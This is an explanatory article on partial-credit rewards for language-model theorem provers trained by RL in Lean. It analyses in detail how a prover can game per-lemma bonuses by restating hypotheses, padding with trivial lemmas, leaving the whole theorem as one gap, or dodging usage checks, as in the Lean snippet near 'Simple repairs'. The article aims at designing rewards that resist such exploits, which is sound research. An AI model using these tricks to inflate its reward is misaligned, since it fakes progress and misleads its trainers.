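# Partial credit for proved subgoals and lemmas in reinforcement learning for formal theorem proving

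## Goals, lemmas and rewards in formal theorem proving

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Programs that check these proofs, such as Lean and Isabelle, are called proof assistants. For decades people wrote such proofs by hand, with some help from automatic search. Language models now write them too, and developers often train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a proof, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and the training procedure makes accepted attempts more likely.

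The usual reward is binary. An attempt earns 1 if the proof assistant accepts a complete proof of the root theorem (the statement the model has to prove) and 0 otherwise. A failed attempt may still contain valid proofs of several lemmas, which are intermediate statements the model proposed along the way, but a binary reward gives no credit for them. Partial credit is any reward or training weight given to proved lemmas, or to a way of splitting up the theorem, while the root theorem is still unproved. It is appealing for hard theorems, where nearly every attempt fails. However, a model can earn partial credit by proving lemmas that don't help prove the root theorem. How serious this problem is depends on what the proof assistant checks and where in training the credit is applied.

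### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof is a very long chain of small logical steps. People and models write a shorter script, which the proof assistant expands into these steps. A small trusted component, the kernel, checks that each step follows the rules of the logic.

In Lean, the script produces a proof term, a full record of the argument that the kernel checks and other programs can recheck. Isabelle keeps no such record by default. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that only Isabelle's kernel can create objects of the type "theorem", and that it does so only by applying inference rules to axioms and earlier theorems. A sceptic therefore has to trust Isabelle's kernel but can write a separate checker for Lean proofs. The difference hardly matters for a training reward, since either kernel's verdict is far more reliable than a human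 grader's.

According to Lean's documentation, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. The kernel also doesn't check whether a statement is useful, so it accepts a proof of 1 = 1 just as it accepts a proof of a deep theorem.

A proof assistant keeps track of what remains to be proved. A goal is a statement to prove, together with the hypotheses that the proof may use. A tactic is an instruction that, in Lean's definition, either fails or replaces a goal with a list of new goals, called subgoals. If the list is empty, nothing remains to prove. Suppose the hypotheses are p and q and the goal is "p and q". One tactic splits the goal into two subgoals, p and q. The tactic `assumption`, which searches the hypotheses for an exact match, then closes each of them. Isabelle works similarly. The first example in Nipkow (2021), *Programming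 and Proving in Isabelle/HOL*, is an induction over the natural numbers that leaves one subgoal for zero and another for the step from m to m + 1.

Longer proofs need intermediate facts, which both systems introduce with the keyword `have`. A `have` statement states a fact, opens it as a subgoal, and makes it available as a hypothesis for the rest of the proof. Lean's tutorial explains that the proof splits into a part s, which proves the intermediate fact p, and a part t, which proves the final conclusion assuming p. Lean then plugs s into t. But t does not have to use p, so a `have` statement can introduce a fact that the rest of the proof never uses.

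The last keyword, `sorry`, closes any goal without a proof, even a false one, and Lean prints a warning. It proves nothing, but it is useful for working from the top down. A user writes the main steps, puts `sorry` under each, checks whether the proof assistant accepts the structure, and then replaces each `sorry` with a proof. A sketch is a proof whose structure the assistant has accepted but whose lemmas may still lack proofs, and each `sorry` in it is a gap.

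Anyone who builds a reward on Lean has to be careful with the keyword `sorry`, which Lean implements as an extra axiom. The editor still marks a theorem as successful when its own proof is clean but it relies on a lemma that contains `sorry`. Finding the gap requires a separate command that lists every axiom the theorem uses. Lean's documentation groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones. For both, it recommends a stricter tool that compares the statement with a trusted copy, forbids extra axioms and can run several independent kernels.

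### Good and bad lemmas for one theorem

Given an integer n and a hypothesis h that n is odd, the root theorem is that 8 divides n² − 1. For example, if n = 7, then n² − 1 = 48 = 8 × 6.

An honest proof goes like this. Because n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Squaring and subtracting 1 gives 4k² + 4k, which is 4k(k + 1). One of two neighbouring integers is always even, so k(k + 1) = 2j for some integer j, and n² − 1 = 8j. As a Lean sketch:

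```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have h1 : n^2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (k * (k + 1)) := by sorry
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := h2
  exact ⟨j, by rw [h1, hj]; ring⟩
```

The `obtain` lines take k from the hypothesis and j from the second lemma, both of which state that a number with a certain property exists. The final line uses j as the number that, multiplied by 8, gives n² − 1. Both `have` statements are still unproved, but each is easier to prove than the theorem, since one is routine algebra and the other is a standard fact about consecutive integers. The final line depends on both.

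A model could also write "n is odd" and prove it by h. This lemma is a restatement, which repeats a hypothesis or the root theorem in the same or slightly different words. The `assumption` tactic proves "n is odd" immediately.

It could also write "n² is at least 0", which is true and has a one-line proof but has no bearing on divisibility by 8. This is a side lemma, meaning a proved lemma that is not needed to prove the root theorem.

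The third bad idea looks more like mathematics. The model states the lemma "there is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m", leaves it as `sorry`, and correctly derives the root theorem from it. Nipkow gives Isabelle's definition of divisibility, under which b divides a when some k satisfies a = b·k, so the lemma is just the root theorem with that definition unfolded. This is a one-gap decomposition, because the only unproved statement in the file contains all the difficulty. A model could disguise the lemma better, say as "n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8", and then a simple comparison of its text with the root theorem's would not show that they are equivalent.

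A kernel accepts all of these, since the restatement and the side lemma have valid proofs and the one-gap decomposition is a valid sketch. They differ from lemmas that make real progress in how they relate to the root theorem, which is hard to determine from a failed attempt. A program can look up which lemmas a finished proof used, but an attempt that broke off before the final step has no finished proof to check.

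### Local and global correctness

Two terms help to keep apart "the structure is fine" and "the theorem has a proof". They come from Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, who let a model propose lemmas in the middle of an Isabelle proof and then prove each one separately. They write such a proof as a sequence

$$t_1\; l_1\; t_2\; l_2 \;\cdots\; t_k\; l_k\; t_{k+1},$$

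where the $t$'s are ordinary pieces of proof script and the $l$'s are statements of proposed lemmas. The proof is locally correct if the proof assistant accepts $t_1 \ldots t_{k+1}$ once $l_1, \ldots, l_k$ are among the facts it may use for free.

A lemma's proof can introduce further lemmas, so a full attempt forms a tree with the root theorem at the top. A proof is globally correct if it is locally correct and all of its lemmas have globally correct proofs, down to lemmas that need no others. Dong and colleagues define global correctness relative to a pool of proofs. For example, if one attempt correctly derives the theorem from a lemma that is left unproved, and another attempt contains a proof of that lemma, the two together count as a globally correct proof.

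In this set-up a lemma must state every hypothesis it needs, so the algebraic step in the example becomes "if n = 2k + 1, then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)". A `have` statement inside a Lean proof can omit the condition because the hypotheses at that point in the proof are already available.

The Lean sketch above and the one-gap decomposition are both locally correct, and the sketch becomes globally correct once both gaps have proofs. Local correctness alone is trivial to achieve, because any theorem has a locally correct proof that proposes as a lemma either the theorem itself or a false statement, from which everything follows. Requiring the root theorem to be globally correct rules out these tricks, but the binary reward already measures that. The restatement and the side lemma are also globally correct in their own right. A partial-credit scheme therefore cannot rely on either notion alone if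 it is to favour genuine lemmas.

### Rewards and the GRPO algorithm

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$ that assigns a probability to every possible proof text y, given a theorem statement x. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores an attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), describes the basic method, which is to sample some attempts, subtract a baseline from each reward, and make each attempt more or less probable in proportion to the result. The baseline does not change the average update, but a good one reduces the noise.

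Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. For each theorem the policy writes a group of G attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one, with a cap on how far a single update can go.

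*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this algorithm with a binary reward and 32 attempts per theorem. If exactly one attempt succeeds, then μ = 1/32 and σ = √31/32, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of √31, about 5.6, and each failure gets −1/√31, about −0.18. The single success therefore has a large effect on the update. But all 31 failures get the same advantage, whether an attempt proved both honest lemmas and slipped on the last line or consisted of gibberish. *Learning from Failures* (2026) makes this point about GRPO in general.

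If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found that 69% of groups gave no signal in a training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with four attempts per group. They also prove that the real rate is always higher than an estimate based on the average success rate, because problems differ in difficulty. A mixture of very easy and very hard problems produces more groups where every attempt has the same result than the same number of moderately hard problems does.

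For hard theorems the trouble is almost entirely on the failing side. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group contains at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^G.$$

With p = 0.001 and G = 32, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999³², or about 3%. The other 97% of groups use compute but provide no learning signal. The model would need 693 attempts at the theorem for an even chance of at least one success. A binary reward is called sparse when successes are this rare.

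Developers can avoid sparse rewards by choosing which problems to train on. Ren and colleagues restricted this stage of training to theorems that were challenging but that their model could already sometimes solve. This keeps the groups informative, but it leaves out the theorems for which partial credit would matter most.

One can also change the baseline. Nie and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that the advantage is A = 2r − 1. Every success gets +1 and every failure −1, even in a group where everything failed. At group size four, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.4% to 73.8%. This large gain came without any partial credit, so not every stalled training run should be blamed on a lack of intermediate rewards. The fixed baseline probably helps much less at p = 0.001, though. Penalizing all failures equally gives the model no information about which of them came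 close, and the penalties cancel out when averaged over many groups, so the remaining signal still comes from the rare successes. Partial credit is meant to extract information from the failures themselves.

### Four places for the credit

When a model fails to prove the root theorem but does prove a lemma, a developer can assign credit for the lemma in four places. The choice largely determines what the model can gain from bad lemmas, because a policy drifts towards useless lemmas only if the credit is applied to the words in which it chose them.

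The simplest option is to give partial credit to the whole attempt. A complete proof still earns a reward of 1, and a failed attempt earns a smaller bonus, for example one proportional to the share of its lemmas that it proved. Failed attempts can then earn different rewards, so a group of failures produces a training signal again. The signal is crude because every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage when GRPO has only one reward for the finished output, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If an attempt earns an above-average bonus by proving "n is odd" from h, training reinforces the decision to state that lemma, its one-line proof, and any useless steps that followed. This arrangement is the most vulnerable to restatements and side lemmas.

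The developer can instead train on the lemma separately, with its statement as the input and its proof as the output. Dong and colleagues give a correctly proved lemma a reward of 1 as its own training example, even when the original theorem remains unproved. The model gets better at proving that lemma and others like it. Because the lemma's statement is part of the input, this example does not directly reinforce the choice of that lemma in the failed attempt. Padding an attempt with trivial lemmas such as "n² is at least 0" mostly adds easy examples to the training data. This wastes effort and may skew what the model practises, but it encourages padding less than rewarding the attempt for those lemmas would.

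A third option adds only the subgoal's statement to the training problems, whether or not it has been proved, and the model attempts it from scratch for an ordinary binary reward. Ren and colleagues turn the `have` statements of a sketch into new theorems in this way, in one version with the earlier subgoals as extra hypotheses and in another without them. Bad subgoals are fairly harmless here under GRPO. All 32 attempts at a trivial subgoal such as "n is odd, given that n is odd" succeed, so all the advantages are zero. The lemma from the one-gap decomposition is about as hard as the root theorem, so its groups fail about as often. Training directly on successful proofs, as Ren and colleagues did with these subgoals, does not cancel out the trivial ones automatically, so their proofs enter the data.

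Finally, the credit can go to the decomposition itself. The model writes a sketch, and a program or another model scores how well it divides up the work, possibly before any attempt to fill the gaps. This rewards the choice of lemmas more directly than any other arrangement, so the training depends heavily on how good the score is. If the score checks only that the sketch is locally correct, a sketch that leaves the whole proof as a single gap gets full marks. A better score has to include an estimate of how hard the remaining gaps are, which the kernel does not supply.

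## What a bonus for each proved subgoal pays for

The simplest way to give a failed attempt partial credit is to add a bonus to its reward. Suppose an attempt states n lemmas and proves m of them. The developer can pay a fixed amount b for each proved lemma, or pay β times the proved fraction:

$$r_{\text{count}} = S + b\,m, \qquad r_{\text{fraction}} = S + \beta\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

Here S is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. Neither formula needs a human grader or a second model, because the proof assistant can check each lemma on its own.

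### When the lemmas are fixed in advance

The bonus works well when someone other than the model chooses the lemmas. Suppose a hard theorem comes with a proof sketch that leaves three lemmas to prove, and the model has an independent 0.1 chance of proving each one. The chance of a full proof is then 0.001, so about 97% of groups of 32 attempts give no signal under a binary reward. But 27% of attempts prove at least one lemma. The chance that all 32 prove none is about 1 in 25,000, so nearly every group gives a signal with the bonus.

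Rewarding the fraction of lemmas proved also encourages progress toward a full proof. If the model's chance of proving each of the three lemmas rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected fraction doubles and the chance of a full proof rises eightfold, to 0.008. The model can't raise the fraction by changing the list of lemmas, and only a full proof gets a fraction of 1.

Some evidence from outside theorem proving suggests that a small bonus can help in this way. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small language model on 30 competition problems, treating its own most frequent answer to each problem as correct. They added a bonus for solutions in which the model's uncertainty varied overall but changed smoothly along the way. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher than without the bonus. The bonus applied to groups with mixed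 answers as well as unanimous ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the newly active unanimous groups.

The trouble starts when the model writes the lemmas itself.

### Padding the count and the fraction

In the earlier example of proving that 8 divides n² − 1 for odd n, suppose each proved lemma adds a bonus of b = 0.1. An attempt that proves the theorem through its two genuine lemmas receives a reward of 1.2. An attempt that restates "n is odd" thirteen times, proves each copy from the hypothesis h and then stops without proving the theorem receives 1.3.

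Side lemmas such as "n² is at least 0" and "n² + 1 is at least 0" earn the bonus just as well as restating h does. Only the length of the attempt limits how many the prover can add. Ren and colleagues allowed their prover 32,768 tokens per attempt. A line restating h takes perhaps fifteen tokens, so an attempt has room for about two thousand of them. Lowering b to 0.001 wouldn't be enough, because two thousand such lines would still earn a total bonus of about 2.

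The fraction can't exceed 1, which limits the bonus from repetition alone. But trivial lemmas can still raise the fraction when the main step is unproved. An attempt that proves the algebraic lemma but fails on "k(k + 1) is even" has proved one lemma of two and earns 0.5β. Another attempt leaves "there is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m" as a gap and proves "n is odd" and "n² is at least 0". It earns 0.67β, although its gap is the whole theorem. With nine trivial lemmas around the same gap it would earn 0.9β, and with 99 it would earn 0.99β.

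The expected fraction of lemmas proved is the average of the lemmas' chances of being proved. Adding a lemma raises this average if the lemma is easier than the current average and lowers it if the lemma is harder. The bonus therefore rewards the model for adding easy lemmas and leaving out hard ones.

The bonus also rewards the model for merging hard lemmas. Suppose a proof is split into four lemmas, two that the model is certain to prove and two that it proves independently with probability 0.1 each. The expected fraction proved is 2.2/4 = 0.55. If the model joins the two hard lemmas into one statement, "A and B", it proves that statement with probability 0.01, and the expected fraction rises to 2.01/3 = 0.67. The chance of a full proof is 0.01 either way. The merged version is less useful to a person or another program trying to finish the proof, but it gets a higher expected reward at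 any positive β.

### How large β has to be

Whether padding beats an honest split depends on β. Consider a theorem with two possible decompositions:

- An honest split has three lemmas, each with an independent chance of 0.5. The chance of a full proof is 0.5³ = 0.125, and the expected fraction is 0.5.
- A padded attempt has nine trivial lemmas and one gap that the model fills with a chance of 0.01. The chance of a full proof is 0.01, and the expected fraction is 9.01/10 = 0.901.

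The expected rewards are 0.125 + 0.5β and 0.01 + 0.901β. Padding wins when

$$\beta > \frac{0.125 - 0.01}{0.901 - 0.5} \approx 0.29.$$

A bonus of 0.3 is enough to make training favor an attempt that is 12 times less likely to prove the theorem. If only failed attempts receive the bonus, so that a full proof earns exactly 1, the threshold falls to about 0.22. If the bonus is instead a fixed amount b for each lemma, training favors the padded attempt once b exceeds 0.015.

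More padding lowers the threshold for β, but only up to a point:

| Trivial lemmas around the gap | Expected fraction | Padding wins when β exceeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.802 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.23 |

For this theorem, a β below 0.23 is safe no matter how many trivial lemmas surround the gap, but the safe value depends on the theorem. If each honest lemma instead has a 0.1 chance of being proved, and the padded gap a 0.0001 chance, the threshold drops to about 0.001. A training set contains theorems of varying difficulty, and no single β is both safe for the hard ones and large enough to matter on the others.

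This comparison ignores that the model can pad the honest split too. Adding the nine trivial lemmas to the three honest ones leaves the chance of a full proof at 0.125 and raises the expected fraction to 0.875. The one-gap decomposition earns more reward than this padded split only when β exceeds 4.4. On moderately hard theorems, a modest bonus is therefore more likely to produce a proof that mixes useful lemmas with many trivial ones. On the harder theorem, the padded honest split earns more only up to a β of about 0.007.

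### β cancels when every attempt fails

These thresholds assume that training increases the expected reward. GRPO doesn't quite do that, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group. In a group where every attempt fails, S is 0 throughout and the reward of attempt i is $\beta f_i$, where $f_i$ is its proved fraction. The mean is $\beta\bar f$ and the standard deviation is $\beta\sigma_f$, so

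$$A_i = \frac{\beta f_i - \beta \bar f}{\beta \sigma_f} = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{\sigma_f}.$$

β has disappeared. A bonus of 0.001 steers training in this group exactly as strongly as a bonus of 1. The same algebra removes b from a payment per lemma.

Gwak and Ritter derive this result for groups in which all attempts give the same answer. They also account for the tiny constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which the formula above omits. The constant is 0.000001 in their code, so β matters again only when the bonuses differ by amounts about that small. They also point out that equal advantages don't guarantee equal changes to the model, because clipping and other parts of the algorithm also affect the update.

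A padded attempt's advantage depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose that in a group of 32, one padded attempt proves nine of its ten lemmas, and the other failed attempts each prove one of three genuine lemmas. The table gives the padded attempt's advantage when all 32 attempts fail and when one of the others is a full proof.

| β | All 32 attempts fail | One attempt is a full proof |
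|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 5.6 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.61 |

When the group contains a full proof, a small β gives the bonus a small effect, as intended. When it doesn't, the padded attempt gets an advantage of 5.6, the same as a lone full proof gets under a binary reward, even though it proved only nine trivial lemmas and left a gap unfilled.

Starting with a large β and lowering it gradually during training doesn't solve this, because in the failed groups the bonus keeps its full strength until β is almost zero. In the example, β would have to fall to about 0.00001 before the padded attempt's advantage halved.

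Padding also makes groups with no successful attempt more common. If every attempt is a genuine split with a 0.125 chance of success, 1.4% of groups have no success, compared with 72% if every attempt is padded and has a 0.01 chance. As the model pads more often, it produces fewer full proofs that could train it out of padding.

The division also magnifies small differences. If 31 failed attempts each prove half their lemmas and one proves 51%, that one also gets 5.6. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in a language model trained to recommend items. The reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item, and after the division an item named by one person out of 40 could earn as much as an item named by all 40. In one run the model drifted far from its starting point and training diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally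 once the developers controlled the length of its output, so such a collapse is a worst case.

Rewarding each proved lemma also causes a problem when every attempt in a group succeeds. Correct proofs can contain different numbers of lemmas, so GRPO reinforces whichever contains the most. Rewarding the fraction of lemmas proved avoids this, because every complete proof scores 1 and GRPO gives them all zero advantage.

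### Training without the division

Some variants of GRPO don't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. One is Dr. GRPO, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced to correct biases in the original algorithm. The advantage in a failed group is then $\beta(f_i - \bar f)$, so halving β halves the advantage. In the example above, the padded attempt gets an advantage of 0.055 at β = 0.1, while a full proof in another group gets about 1.

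*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean gives an unbiased estimate of the direction that raises expected reward, apart from a constant factor. The thresholds of the previous section therefore apply again, but the bonus still isn't safe. With a success chance of 0.001, a hundred groups contain about three full proofs, with a total advantage of about 3. If each of the other 97 groups contains one padded attempt, the total advantage of those attempts is 5.3 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is 0.53, so here the developer can fix the problem by choosing a smaller bonus.

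Leaving out the division can reduce success on hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems with a binary reward. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. The simulated policy had just one adjustable number per problem, so the exact figures won't carry over to a theorem prover, but the division does give extra weight to hard problems. In contrast, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the model's answers when rewards were noisy and close together. Partial credit on failed proofs probably resembles this second case, because whether a given attempt fills a given gap depends partly on luck.

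A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* suggests for fractional rewards. β then still has an effect in the groups that failed, provided the batch contains a few full proofs. If the entire batch fails, β cancels as before.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups that give no signal and samples new ones. Under a binary reward, the program can find these groups by checking for zero standard deviation or by checking whether all attempts failed or all succeeded, and both rules pick out the same groups. With a bonus, the rules differ when every attempt fails but some attempts earn more bonus than others. The standard-deviation rule keeps such a group, along with any padding the bonus rewarded. The rule based on success discards it, so the bonus can no longer help with theorems on which every attempt fails,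 which are the ones it was meant for.

### Simple repairs

Removing duplicates stops the model from earning a bonus for "n is odd" thirteen times, but not from earning more for "n + 2 is odd", "n + 4 is odd" and so on. Checking in Lean whether two lemmas are equivalent doesn't help, because any two lemmas proved from the same hypotheses trivially imply each other under those hypotheses. A usable test has to limit the effort allowed to derive one lemma from the other, for example by treating them as duplicates only if a particular automatic tactic can do it. The developer then has to decide how powerful that tactic should be.

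In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite finished Lean proofs. One of their scores counts the separate lemmas in a proof, using hand-written rules to exclude trivial and duplicated ones. In one of their examples, the theorem is that one system of modal logic, KD5, is no stronger than another, KD45. The rewritten proof has two lemmas. The first states that every axiom of KD5 is an axiom of KD45, which is the real content of the proof. The second states that if this is so, the theorem follows. It counts as a lemma too, although it only applies an existing library theorem to these two systems. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't remove every debatable decomposition. Since they score only complete proofs, the result is at worst an oddly arranged but valid proof.

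Requiring that the rest of the proof use each lemma wouldn't have caught this example, because the last line uses both. It is also easy to get around on purpose:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n^2 - 1 := by
  have a1 : Odd n := h
  have a2 : Odd n ∧ 0 ≤ n^2 := ⟨a1, sq_nonneg n⟩
  have a3 : ∃ m : ℤ, n^2 - 1 = 8 * m := by sorry
  exact (And.intro a2 a3).2
```

The lemma a1 restates the hypothesis, and a2 combines it with a side lemma. The last line joins a2 and a3 into one statement and then takes the second half, which is a3 again. No two lemmas are identical, and every one appears later in the proof. The fraction is 2/3, but the unproved part, a3, is still the whole theorem. A stricter program could expose this trick by simplifying the proof before looking for used lemmas, but it still couldn't evaluate attempts that broke off early.

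Capping the number of lemmas that earn a bonus limits the damage. If b = 0.1 and only three lemmas count, no failed attempt can earn more than 0.3. But three trivial lemmas are enough to reach the cap. Once the model learns to write them in every attempt, all failures earn 0.3, so groups with no successful attempt again give no training signal and the bonus no longer helps. Limiting how many lemmas an attempt may contain works somewhat better when the bonus depends on the fraction proved. With at most three lemmas, the padded attempt can include only two trivial ones, and the threshold for β rises from 0.29 to 0.68. However, a developer rarely knows in advance how many lemmas a theorem needs.

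*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes another use of the lemma count, in training a model that writes sketches. The reward depends on several factors, including the number of lemmas, a check by Lean, and a language model's judgement of whether the decomposition has reduced the difficulty. It is either +1 or −1, so extra lemmas cannot push it above +1.

Subtracting a penalty c from the reward of each failed attempt raises the threshold to 0.29 × (1 + c), because the padded attempt fails more often. A penalty of 1 therefore doubles it to 0.57. But the penalty has no effect in groups where every attempt fails, which is where padding does the most harm. In those groups it lowers every reward and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same, with or without division by the standard deviation. The penalty would have an effect with the fixed baseline that Nie and colleagues used, since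 that baseline doesn't depend on the group's rewards.

The developer can also give the bonus only when the whole proof succeeds. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports a test of this on a 7-billion-parameter prover. Training with a plain success-or-failure reward gave 68.4% on the 244 problems of the benchmark miniF2F. Adding a bonus based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%, a bonus for powerful automatic tactics gave 68.0%, and a bonus for tactics that reduced the number of open goals gave 67.2%. These results differ from the plain reward's by two problems more, one fewer and three fewer, which is too little to show which reward is better. The tactic-count bonus was supposed to encourage short proofs, but the printed formula adds the number of tactics and so rewards long ones. Giving bonuses only for complete proofs prevents the model from gaining reward by padding a failed proof, but it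 also gives failed attempts no credit at all.

A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests that patches of this kind can't be complete. They call a substitute reward hackable if some change in the policy raises the substitute while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for any set of policies that includes all small variations around at least one policy. On such a set, every non-trivial substitute is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. If the true reward is the chance of proving the root theorem, a bonus that changes the ranking at all is therefore hackable somewhere in that set. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find the exploit, and safe substitutes exist for a finite set of policies. A repair can still be worthwhile if it makes padding harder to find than a real proof. Changing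 how the lemma results combine, for instance by multiplying them instead of averaging, is more promising than filtering the lemmas one at a time.

### A published reward for subgoal structure

Reward Kit, a software library from the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, includes a ready-made reward function for Lean proofs that gives points for subgoals. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions* lists the points:

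| Feature of the attempt | Points |
|---|---|
| No valid attempt at a Lean proof | 0 |
| A theorem whose proof contains `sorry` or `admitted` | 0.1 to 0.4, rising with the number of tactics |
| A complete proof | 0.5, plus up to 0.4 for the complexity of its tactics |
| "Effective use of subgoals" | up to 0.3 more |
| Depth of nesting | up to 0.2 more |

An attempt that exactly matches a supplied answer gets 1. The list includes no points for the number or share of subgoals proved. For an incomplete proof, the function counts tactics, subgoal structure and nesting, all of which a model can increase without making progress on the theorem. If the last two rows apply to incomplete proofs, as the description implies, a heavily nested attempt with a gap can reach 0.9, whereas a complete proof with one simple tactic starts at 0.5.

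The listed criteria also don't include a check by Lean's kernel. The documentation treats a proof as complete if it doesn't use `sorry` or `admitted`, and gives 0.85 as the example score for a proof about the sum of the first n natural numbers. The formal statement in that example is false. It says the numbers in `range n` add up to n(n + 1)/2, but in Lean that range runs from 0 to n − 1. For n = 1, the sum is 0 and the formula gives 1. The last step of the proof therefore equates d² + 3d with d² + 3d + 2. The code is also in Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. A function that gives this proof 0.85 can't be relying on a kernel check.

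Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* recommends the function for evaluating formal proofs in Lean, and elsewhere shows how to combine rewards into a weighted sum. Neither document reports a training run with the function, so there is no evidence of what a prover would learn from it.

Despite its name, the function differs from the reward that Ren and colleagues used to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2. That reward was binary, but early in training it also penalized final proofs that left out any of the `have` lemmas the model had planned in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that the penalty improved accuracy, especially on theorems that needed many steps. Lemmas outside the plan earned nothing extra, but a model could avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas.

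## Combining subgoal results so that the hardest gap counts

A proof needs all its lemmas, so proving nine trivial ones shouldn't make up for failing to prove a hard one. Multiplying the lemma results, or taking the lowest, reflects this better than adding or averaging them.

### Four ways to combine the chances

In the earlier comparison of β values, the honest split has three lemmas, each of which the model proves with probability 0.5. The padded split has nine lemmas that the model always proves and one gap that it fills with probability 0.01.

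| Rule | Honest split | Padded decomposition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum | 1.5 | 9.01 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.901 |
| Product | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The sum and the mean score the padded decomposition higher than the honest split, while the product and the minimum score it lower. If the lemmas are independent, the product is the chance of proving all of them on the first try. Adding a lemma that the model is certain to prove multiplies the product by 1 and leaves the minimum unchanged, so these two rules neither reward nor penalize padding.

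Unlike the product, the minimum can change when lemmas are merged. Joining two lemmas that each have a 0.1 chance of being proved into a single statement "A and B" leaves the product at 0.01 but lowers the minimum from 0.1 to 0.01. The minimum therefore favors keeping hard lemmas separate, which helps a prover that can retry each one. But it doesn't account for the number of lemmas. A plan with thirty lemmas at 0.8 has a minimum of 0.8 and scores higher than the plan with two lemmas at 0.1, although the chance of proving every lemma at the first try is only about 0.001 for the longer plan, compared with 0.01 for the shorter one.

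Adding subgoal results works well when the numbers measure expected effort. A lemma with chance p of being proved on each attempt takes 1/p attempts on average, so the honest split needs 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 attempts and the padded one needs 9 + 100 = 109. Under this rule, each trivial lemma makes a decomposition slightly worse. In *LEVER*, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the rule to guide a proof search, measuring costs in dollars of computing. A decomposition costs the sum of its subgoals, and a goal costs as much as its cheapest decomposition. They prove in Lean that the totals are correct if the estimates for the open subgoals are exact. Their program solved 96.3% of 80 competition problems, compared with 80.0% for an agent working in one long conversation, but they credit the gain to shorter conversations, so the comparison doesn't test the summing rule.

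Some evidence comes from training on informal reasoning, where a learned model scores each step of a solution. In one example from *Stop Summation* (2025), each step's credit was the sum of its own score and the scores of later steps. The model being trained learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. When the minimum replaced the sum, training lowered the probability of every step in the example, and lowered it most for the first incorrect step. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) applies a similar idea to formal proofs, using a soft version of the maximum to combine computed difficulties.

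### Where the chances come from

The table assumes that the model's chance of proving each lemma is known. After a single attempt, each lemma either has a proof or doesn't, so its result is 1 or 0. The product and the minimum of these results are both 1 if every lemma has a proof and 0 otherwise. Both rules then give the same reward as the binary one, and an attempt that proves nine of its ten lemmas gets a reward of 0. Partial credit under either rule requires an estimate of how likely the model is to prove each lemma.

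The chance of proving each lemma can be estimated by attempting it many times. With 32 attempts at each of three lemmas, scoring one decomposition takes 96 attempts, and scoring a GRPO group of 32 decompositions takes 3,072. These attempts are shorter than attempts at the whole theorem, but there are about a hundred times as many. The estimates are still poor for hard lemmas. If each attempt has a 0.01 chance of success, all 32 fail 72% of the time, and measuring that chance to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 10,000 attempts.

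Multiplying the lemmas' raw success rates also gives no credit while any lemma remains unproved. The product is above zero only if every lemma has succeeded at least once, and by then the lemma proofs can be combined to prove the root theorem. Attempting lemmas separately is still a good way to find proofs. If each of three lemmas has a 0.1 chance of being proved per attempt, 32 attempts per lemma will prove all three 90% of the time, while 32 attempts at the whole theorem will prove it only 3% of the time.

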